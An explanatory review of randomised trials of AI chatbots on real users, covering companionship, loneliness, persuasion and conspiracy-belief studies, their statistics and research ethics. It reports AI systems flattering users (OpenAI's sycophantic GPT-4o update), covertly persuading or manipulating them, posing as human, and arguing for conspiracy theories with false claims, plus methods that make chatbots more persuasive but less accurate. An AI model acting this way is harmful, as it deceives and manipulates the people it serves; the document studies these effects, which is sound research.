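# Randomised trials of AI assistants on real users, and the research ethics they require

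## What these trials are and the ethics rules they start from

In a randomised trial of an AI assistant, researchers assign people by chance to different chatbots, or to none, and then compare what happens to each group. For example, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues enrolled 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025 for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Participants had short weekday conversations for four weeks with versions of one chatbot, some of which acted like a friend while others were more impersonal. Nobody knew beforehand whether the friendlier versions would leave people better or worse off.

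Other researchers have used the same method to test whether chatbots change political views, or whether people feel less lonely after giving up AI for a while. AI companies also run randomised comparisons, usually on their own customers. Many people now use AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third of the people in Kirk's sample had done so in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

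### Why surveys and usage logs cannot settle cause

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. The chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have gone looking for a chatbot. Both explanations predict the same correlation, and a bigger survey would only measure it more precisely.

Following the same people over time can help show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse, but it cannot rule out a third event, such as a divorce, that increases both. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less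 connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Usage logs have the same weakness. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran software over almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations to flag emotional content such as pet names or talk of loneliness. Most of the flags came up three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. It would be natural to conclude that voice draws people into emotional talk. But the team also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed, and in it chance decided who got voice and who got text. There they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues. Their explanation is that people who already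 want emotional conversation choose voice. (It may not be the whole explanation, since some participants also had to talk about set topics, which the team expected to dampen emotional use.)

Random assignment doesn't depend on who people are, so every group gets roughly the same proportion of lonely people, talkative people and people going through a divorce. The same is true of traits that no researcher thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what the researchers gave them.

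This only works with a comparison group, whose outcomes the researchers compare with those of the treated group, because people change over a month anyway. Phang's participants were on average less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and socialised less, but all of them had used ChatGPT. Without a group that didn't use it, nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused either change, and the team lists this as something they would fix.

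Randomisation also does not rule out confounding when participants decide something for themselves. The heaviest users in the same trial ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation.

### How to read the results

Trials measure loneliness, trust or political opinion on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group. Take an invented example: people rate their loneliness from 0 to 40, the average is 20, and about two-thirds of them score between 12 and 28. The standard deviation is then 8. If the group with a friendly chatbot averages 22 at the end and the group with a neutral one averages 20, the effect is

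(22 − 20) / 8 = 0.25 SD.

If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person in the friendly group is lonelier than about 60% of the neutral group. That is a modest shift for one person, but it could matter across millions of users.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups on a chatbot service they had built. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The second group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. The third group used only the ordinary chatbot. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by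 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36.

These figures are estimates, and a different sample of participants would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. For the open conversation the range is 0.305 to 0.412, so there is clearly an effect. For the quiet argument it is almost zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be nothing or twice the estimate. Velez and colleagues call this result statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the predicted direction. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the effect estimated for the open conversation.

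Intervals are at least as useful when a trial finds no effect. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people with friendly chatbots and people with distant ones (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05). This is much more informative than "no significant effect", because it makes an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. A few people could still have been greatly harmed, and because both groups had a chatbot, the trial doesn't show how either would have fared without one.

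The 0.034 figure is also an intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not people received the treatment. Only 60% of the people in the quiet-argument group ever had a conversation in which basic income came up, but the average includes the other 40%. Leaving them out would undo the randomisation, because the people who heard the arguments tend to be people who chat about money and work, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

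One can still estimate the effect on those whom the treatment reached. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised by 51 percentage points the share who had heard the chatbot argue its side at least once. Dividing the effect by that share gives

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

provided that assignment changed opinions only by way of those conversations. So low exposure accounts for some of the gap between the quiet chatbot and the open one, but most of it remains. For someone who wants to know what would happen if a company switched such a chatbot on for all its users, the undivided figure is the better guide.

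A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the customary 5% threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is preregistration. As *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes it, researchers fix their design and analysis plan and post it in a public repository before they see any outcomes, then report every analysis they planned. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that a specific prediction that comes true earns more credit than a vague one. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, includes the date of registration, so readers can check that the plan came before the data.

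Naming outcomes in advance matters more when a result could plausibly be due to chance. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a hundred. The team had named loneliness as a main outcome in advance and predicted the direction of the change. If they had picked it afterwards from a list of measures, the same result would be weak evidence.

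### Survey experiments, field experiments and A/B tests

The tenfold gap in the basic income trial comes largely from using two different ways of running an experiment. In a survey experiment, paid participants hold a conversation set by the researchers and answer questions before and after it. Academics or public institutes usually run these studies, and participants know that they are in one, even if they don't know its exact purpose. The open conversation about basic income was a survey experiment. The British companionship trial was in effect a month-long survey experiment, in which participants picked topics from a menu and talked for five to ten minutes each weekday. This design gives researchers tight control and lets them measure the effects of a conversation, but not how often people would have one if they weren't paid.

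A field experiment takes place while people use a system in ordinary life. The quiet chatbot trial was one, and so was the trial in which people gave up AI. The result of a field experiment depends on both how strong the treatment is and how often it reaches people. Velez and colleagues report that the chatbot in their basic income trial raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. People in a field experiment may know that they are in a study. The participants in the basic income trial did, and they also knew that they might come across persuasive material. Their use of the chatbot was only partly ordinary, since the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

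Companies have a third method, the A/B test, in which they randomly give two versions of a product to their own users, usually without asking them. This is the most realistic setting of the three, because the people are real customers who behave as they normally would. The weakness is in what companies choose to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a test of a new version of GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, which looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it in April 2025 on the strength of the positive signals. The model was markedly sycophantic, affirming users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began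 withdrawing it within days. The company concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

Asking people whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to detect this sort of problem, particularly over a short period. On a 100-point scale, participants in the British trial rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones after the first conversation, but only about 4 points more by the twentieth. A company could run a better A/B test by asking about loneliness or dependence and following users for several months, but that would be a psychological experiment on its customers. Phang and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, hold that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it.

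### The ethical starting point

Research ethics in the United States starts from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commissioners wrote mainly with medical and behavioural research in mind and expressly left policy on "social experimentation" to a later body. The report sets out three principles.

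*Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to, such as children or the seriously ill. *Beneficence* means doing no harm, and maximising a study's possible benefits while minimising its possible harms. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commissioners had in mind cases like the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to watch the disease run its course. Chatbot trials raise a much milder version of the issue, because many recruit from websites where people are paid to take part in studies, while the findings benefit everyone who uses a chatbot.

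Informed consent follows from respect for persons. Researchers tell people what the study involves and what its risks are, in terms they understand, and people agree to take part without being threatened or offered an improperly large reward. The law allows exceptions. An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, is a committee that examines a study before it starts and decides whether the risks are justified. US rules require this review only for some research.

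Deception means giving participants false information, or withholding something important, because the study would not work otherwise. For example, a study of covert persuasion would be unlikely to work if the chatbot told participants that it was trying to change their minds about basic income. The Belmont Report permits incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and why, and correcting any false beliefs the study gave them.

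The minimal-risk condition is hard to apply to these trials. Researchers run them because they suspect a harm but don't know how large it is, so a review board has to judge the risk before anyone has measured it. The commissioners recognised the general problem, writing that "avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful" and that the learning may itself expose people to harm.

In the British trial, about 800 people talked to the friendlier versions of the chatbot. They had agreed to take part, and they could stop a conversation and alert the researchers at any point. Companies were already releasing chatbots with the same tendencies. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they grew steadily friendlier, with the typical 2025 model already on the friendly side of the trial's scale. A trial exposes some people to a suspected harm so that others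 can learn from it, whereas releasing the system untested exposes everyone who uses it and may produce no evidence about the harm. But if the system would have helped people, holding it back deprives them of that help. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update, ChatGPT had more than 400 million users a week, and the company's published account of the episode includes no measurement of how those days affected their wellbeing.

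## How a trial of an AI assistant is built

OpenAI would have needed a trial to learn what its sycophantic update did to people, and the answer would have depended on the trial's design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for a sound finding: in this population, assignment to this AI changed this outcome by this much, compared with this alternative, over this period. Researchers have to specify most of these details before the trial begins. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called existing trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled".

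### Setting the treatment

The simplest way to change a chatbot is to write instructions in its system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's first message. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned one version of GPT-4o into three chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged the user. Because language models tend to affirm people, the team ran each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation.

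Instructing a model to behave a certain way takes little effort, and it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot access. But a model may follow instructions only some of the time, so researchers need to check what participants received. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to persuade people to take one side of a question. In conversations about public policy, when the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30% of its replies contained them, so most replies in the manipulative treatment had none. Without that instruction, 9% of its replies contained them.

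Participants can also override a chatbot's instructions. The model receives both the system prompt and a participant's request, such as to talk like a close friend, as text. Developers have trained it to go along with users, so it often follows the later request. When Kirk and colleagues simulated requests of this kind halfway through conversations, chatbots that relied on prompts shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of friendliness. This could seriously damage a trial, because lonely participants are probably the most likely to ask a cold chatbot for warmth, and they would then be choosing their own treatment.

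The team used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes through a series of layers. A steering vector is a second list of the same length, which researchers add at one of those layers. The team trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant, until adding the vector made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. From that layer on, the model works with

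activations + λ × vector,

where λ is the dose. The trial used five doses, from −1 (the most distant) to +1 (the friendliest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The addition happens inside the model whatever the participant types, and the same simulated requests moved the steered chatbots by less than 0.25 points.

A graded dose can show patterns that a comparison of the two extremes would miss. For example, participants found the moderately friendly chatbot (λ = 0.5) the most engaging. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A vector may also change more than researchers intend. On a test of sycophancy, the steered model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of friendliness and flattery in this trial.

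Outside researchers cannot change what ChatGPT does for a random half of its users, so some build their own chatbot service. Velez and colleagues let people use theirs for four weeks before assigning them to groups, so participants already knew and trusted the service when some of the chatbots began to argue. Researchers who run their own service can control the chatbot's instructions for months, but people may treat an unfamiliar service differently from their usual assistant.

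The last option is to take AI away from people who already use it. A trial that gives people a chatbot mostly shows what happens when they start using one, and Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't yet use AI are becoming hard to find. In their trial, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. Even so, about 19% of those who completed the two weeks had broken the ban. The team also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it.

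### Choosing the comparison

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people do one activity for fifteen minutes and measured how lonely they felt before and after.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
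| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot looks 11.7 points better than doing nothing, 3.7 points better than YouTube and no better than a person. Much of the 11.7-point difference arose because the people who did nothing grew lonelier during that time.

A longer trial shows the same thing. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a study from the University of British Columbia (UBC), randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a fellow student they didn't know, or writing a short diary entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students who texted Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in the diary. But Sam did no better than the diary at reducing loneliness, and only the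 students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

Which of these comparisons is right depends on the purpose of the trial. Doing nothing is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise sit alone. A university choosing between buying its students a chatbot and pairing the students with each other needs the comparison with a person.

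To find out which part of the experience matters, researchers give the comparison group everything except that part. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day on either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games. Both tasks take the same time and involve words on a screen, so a difference between the groups would point to the companionship rather than the daily routine. After 21 days they found no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that were also one-sided, so their trial measures what conversation adds to such information. On one measure, a chatbot recommending a health supplement did worse than the cards.

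Trials that test a single trait, such as sycophancy, usually compare the chatbot with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues also included a group without AI. But that group only filled in the first and last surveys, while the others discussed personal problems twelve times in three weeks, so any difference could come from the chatbot or from the repeated reflection. Researchers also can't easily stop people in a no-AI group from opening ChatGPT on their own, which would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

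### One conversation or many weeks

Alongside their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues ran another in which 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a survey about a month later. Friendlier chatbots made people keener to seek AI company in future only in the month-long trial. A team that had run just the short one would have reported no effect. (Chance did not decide who entered which trial, so a direct comparison of the two is weaker evidence than a comparison within either.)

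Short trials can also exaggerate effects, since the friendlier chatbots lost much of their appeal over the month. The longest treatment in any of these trials is the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, so none of them measures effects over years. A trial that assigns five to ten minutes each weekday is also weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Measuring the outcome

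Most wellbeing trials use validated scales, which are questionnaires that earlier researchers have tested to see whether the questions agree with one another and measure what they should. The best known in these trials is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its full version has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", which people score from 0 (never) to 3 (often). Kirk's trial used an eight-question version, as did the 28-day ChatGPT trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Kirk and colleagues also used the WHO-5, which has five questions on general wellbeing, the PHQ-GAD-4, which has four on depression and anxiety, and a scale of social connection. Because the answers were strongly correlated, they combined all 23 questions into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

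Two trials can both report on "loneliness" but measure different things. De Freitas's participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment, whereas the full UCLA scale measures how lonely a person feels in general. A chatbot could make people feel less lonely for a quarter of an hour without making them less lonely in general, and the students who talked to Sam fit this pattern.

Questionnaires are also open to demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Drug trials guard against this with placebos, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that it is difficult to hide from people whether they have AI. It is much easier to hide which chatbot they have, and Ibrahim's participants did not know which one they had. Zhao and colleagues asked their comparison group to give up AI for one day, partly so that everyone would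 experience giving it up.

Researchers can also avoid drawing attention to what they are testing, because what participants know can change the result. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different moral values, and did not point this out to participants during the task. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 participants, chatbots were less persuasive when people knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them.

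Another remedy is to measure what people do, preferably when they have to give up time or money to do it. Akbulut and colleagues let participants sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented. The chatbot did better than the cards at changing opinions on public policy and at getting signatures, but not clearly better at getting donations. Measuring only opinions would have made it look more powerful. In Kirk's trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot.

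With usage logs, researchers don't have to rely on people's memory of what they did. Two weeks after Zhao's ban ended, people from the two-week group reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the comparison group. The ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. People may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or the records may have been too few and too variable to show a real change.

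### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If researchers ran the trial over and over, the difference between the two averages would vary with a standard error of √(2/n). A result passes the usual 5% two-sided test if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of such trials to pass, which is the customary target and is called 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.80 in all. So an effect of d standard deviations requires

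d = 2.80 × √(2/n), or n = 15.7 / d² people per group.

Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, like that of the single open conversation about basic income, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 390, and 0.1 SD takes 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

The same formula gives the smallest effect that a trial of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting.

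| Trial | People in each group | Smallest effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, chatbot or YouTube | 54 and 37 | 0.60 |
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika or word games | about 91 | 0.41 |
| Li, chatbot or diary | about 99 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks or one day without AI | 306 and 319 | 0.22 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic or neutral | about 340 | 0.21 |
| Kirk and colleagues, friendlier or more distant | about 800 | 0.14 |

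These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because most of the trials also measured people at the start. People who are lonely at the start of the month are usually still lonely at the end, and researchers can subtract that predictable part. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, a trial needs only about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Surveying people repeatedly reduces the number further. This is how Zhao's team, who had planned to detect an effect of 0.3, could find a statistically significant effect of 0.10.

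Even with that gain, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's is too small to reliably detect the effects that matter here. If Replika made people lonelier by 0.1 SD, such a trial would detect it less than one time in five. Guingrich and Graziano's finding of no significant difference is therefore what one would expect whether Replika had no effect, did slight harm or did slight good. Small trials also distort positive findings. At this size, an estimate has to exceed about 0.2 SD to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.1 SD, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least twice the true effect. Even the largest of these trials are too small to detect harms that affect only a few users in thousands.

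*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims. That raises the 15.7 in the formula to 26.6, so a trial would need about 70% more people. Zhao's result on loneliness, with a p-value of about 3%, would not meet the stricter threshold.

### Dropout and multiple outcomes

Randomisation makes groups alike at the start, but more people may drop out of one group than another. In a week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the comparison group. The chatbot group's daily session took about 20 minutes, while the other group's took less than two. If the people who quit were the ones the chatbot wasn't helping, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it was.

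Zhao's trial had the opposite pattern. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI, 86% finished, compared with 74% of those assigned to one day, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If, in both groups, the people who left ended up half a standard deviation (SD) less lonely than those who stayed, the uneven dropout would create a false benefit of about 0.06 SD, more than half of the reported 0.10. If they ended up lonelier by the same amount, it would hide a benefit of that size. The team got similar results to the main analysis when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments only work if the recorded data explain who left.

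Researchers can cause the same problem by excluding people after assignment. One group in De Freitas's fifteen-minute trial talked to a chatbot that posed as a human, and the team analysed only the 37% who believed it.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, and researchers can correct for this. For example, a trial might have four outcomes with p-values of 0.015, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Ibrahim's team used, limits the chance of even one false positive. Its threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and since 0.015 is larger, none of the four outcomes counts as a finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Zhao's team used for most outcomes, limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Its threshold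 for the second smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/4 = 0.025, and since 0.02 is smaller, the first two outcomes count. The same data can give two findings or none depending on the method, which is a good reason to choose the method in advance.

### Paid participants and outdated models

Guingrich and Graziano, who recruited through the website Prolific, paid participants $110 for the full three weeks. Payment keeps people talking to a chatbot they might otherwise have abandoned. When Li's study ended, students who had texted Sam were less likely to continue than those who had texted a person. Results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK, the US and India, and India differed significantly from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons.

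Models also change faster than journals publish. De Freitas's fifteen-minute trial used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, in April 2023, and the journal article came out in 2026. Ibrahim's team ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Using one fixed version is good practice, since an update halfway through would change the treatment, but the results then describe an old model.

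A trial of a trait, such as friendliness, may stay relevant longer than a trial of a product if researchers can measure how much of the trait newer models have. Kirk and colleagues did this by scoring released models on the same scale as their own. The typical 2025 model scored a dose of about 0.28, roughly halfway between the unsteered Llama and the version participants found most engaging.

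## Persuasion trials with assigned conversations

Nearly all the evidence that chatbots can change people's minds comes from survey experiments, such as the one in which participants had a single open conversation about basic income with a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, tested whether a conversation with a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Many researchers had assumed that no brief conversation could dislodge such a belief, because people seemed to hold it for reasons other than evidence, such as distrust of official sources or loyalty to a group. Each participant described a theory they believed and gave their reasons. A language model condensed the answer into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely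 false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot then argued against the statement, addressing the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated it again. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) put the effects in their two original experiments at 0.79 and 1.15 SD.

The average across trials is lower. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg run the AI Trials Observatory, a review, updated as new trials appear, of randomised trials on whether generative AI makes people's beliefs more accurate. Citing its November 2026 release, Velez and colleagues report that conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

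To find out why the conversations work, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. They told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the chatbot's replies, told it to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot had to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned argument.

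A comparison group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. This group was needed because the team analysed only people who had rated their belief at 50 or above. People selected for a high score tend to score a little lower the next time even if nobody tries to persuade them, and without a comparison group this drop would look like persuasion.

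These experiments are good evidence that facts matter, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. The team sized the experiment that tested most of the changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect. If a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality contributed a fifth of the effect, the experiment could easily have missed it.

Chatbots can also persuade people with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against the theory and rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it. The standard GPT-4o,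 with its safeguards, complied just as readily and was about as persuasive in both directions.

Debunking did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so users' ratings would not reveal that a chatbot was misleading them.

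The 12.1-point fall equals 1.06 SD, a large figure because the starting scores lay close together. Everyone had chosen a theory they were unsure about, so the standard deviation was only about 11 points. If people's beliefs had ranged across the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same fall would have been 0.4 SD. Trials that admit only believers also narrow the range of starting scores. Effects in standard deviations are therefore hard to compare across conspiracy trials, and points on the scale are often more informative.

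In a further experiment, the team told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories as false, down from 22.8%. The team recruited the two experiments separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the standard or truthful version. A simple instruction therefore seems to prevent most of the increase in belief, provided that whoever controls the chatbot chooses to use it. The remaining 4.6-point increase suggests that a chatbot can mislead people with mostly true claims, since the same fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

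Newer models may also refuse the task: GPT-5.2 almost entirely declined to argue for conspiracies. The false beliefs could also be corrected, at least immediately. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started.

In all these trials, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with AI to internet searches in trials with 2,858 people in the UK. The two were equally effective at increasing belief in true political information and reducing belief in misinformation. Talking to a chatbot about politics does not in itself seem to mislead people more than searching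 the internet does.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of trials tested which features of a chatbot make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average participant moved 10 points along the scale, not that 10% of people changed sides.

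The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The table shows how much each feature added.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
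| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the chatbot to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest, and among commercial models size did not reliably predict persuasion. Post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, can matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed mainly in post-training, yet the gap in persuasion between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

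The team also tried post-training designed purely for persuasion. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no clear difference. The researchers had more success with a *reward model*, which they trained on more than 56,000 other conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without one of the largest models, but it needs data on what has persuaded people before.

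Personalisation mattered much less than many people feared. The team gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, ideology and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. However, an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have meant different things by personalisation.

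Providing information was the most effective of the eight strategies that the team assigned at random. The chatbot moved people by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to use a doorstep campaigning method based on listening and sharing experiences, worked less well than the basic instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

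The number of claims may not be the cause, though. Researchers randomised which instruction the chatbot received, but not how many claims it then made, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or better organised. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so it could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. In the conspiracy experiments, halving the length of the replies did little to reduce their persuasive effect, so perhaps a few facts that answer a person's own reasons work as well as a long list.

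The same explanation might account for another difference between the two sets of trials. For political issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message, but for conspiracy beliefs, a single message worked about as well as a conversation. That single message responded to reasons the participant had just written down. If conversation helps mainly because the chatbot can find out what a person thinks, a message that already takes this into account would be nearly as persuasive.

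The team checked 466,769 claims and found that where its methods made chatbots more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A chatbot that produces as many supporting claims as possible may run out of accurate ones. The loss of accuracy may depend on which side the evidence favours, since an instruction to be truthful barely weakened a chatbot's case against conspiracy theories. On many political questions the evidence favours neither side so clearly, and a company that rewarded its model only for changing minds would probably get more false claims, even if it never asked for them.

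The newest models in these experiments were the leading ones of May 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The comparisons between methods may apply to newer models better than the exact effect sizes do, though stronger models could also use personal information more skilfully.

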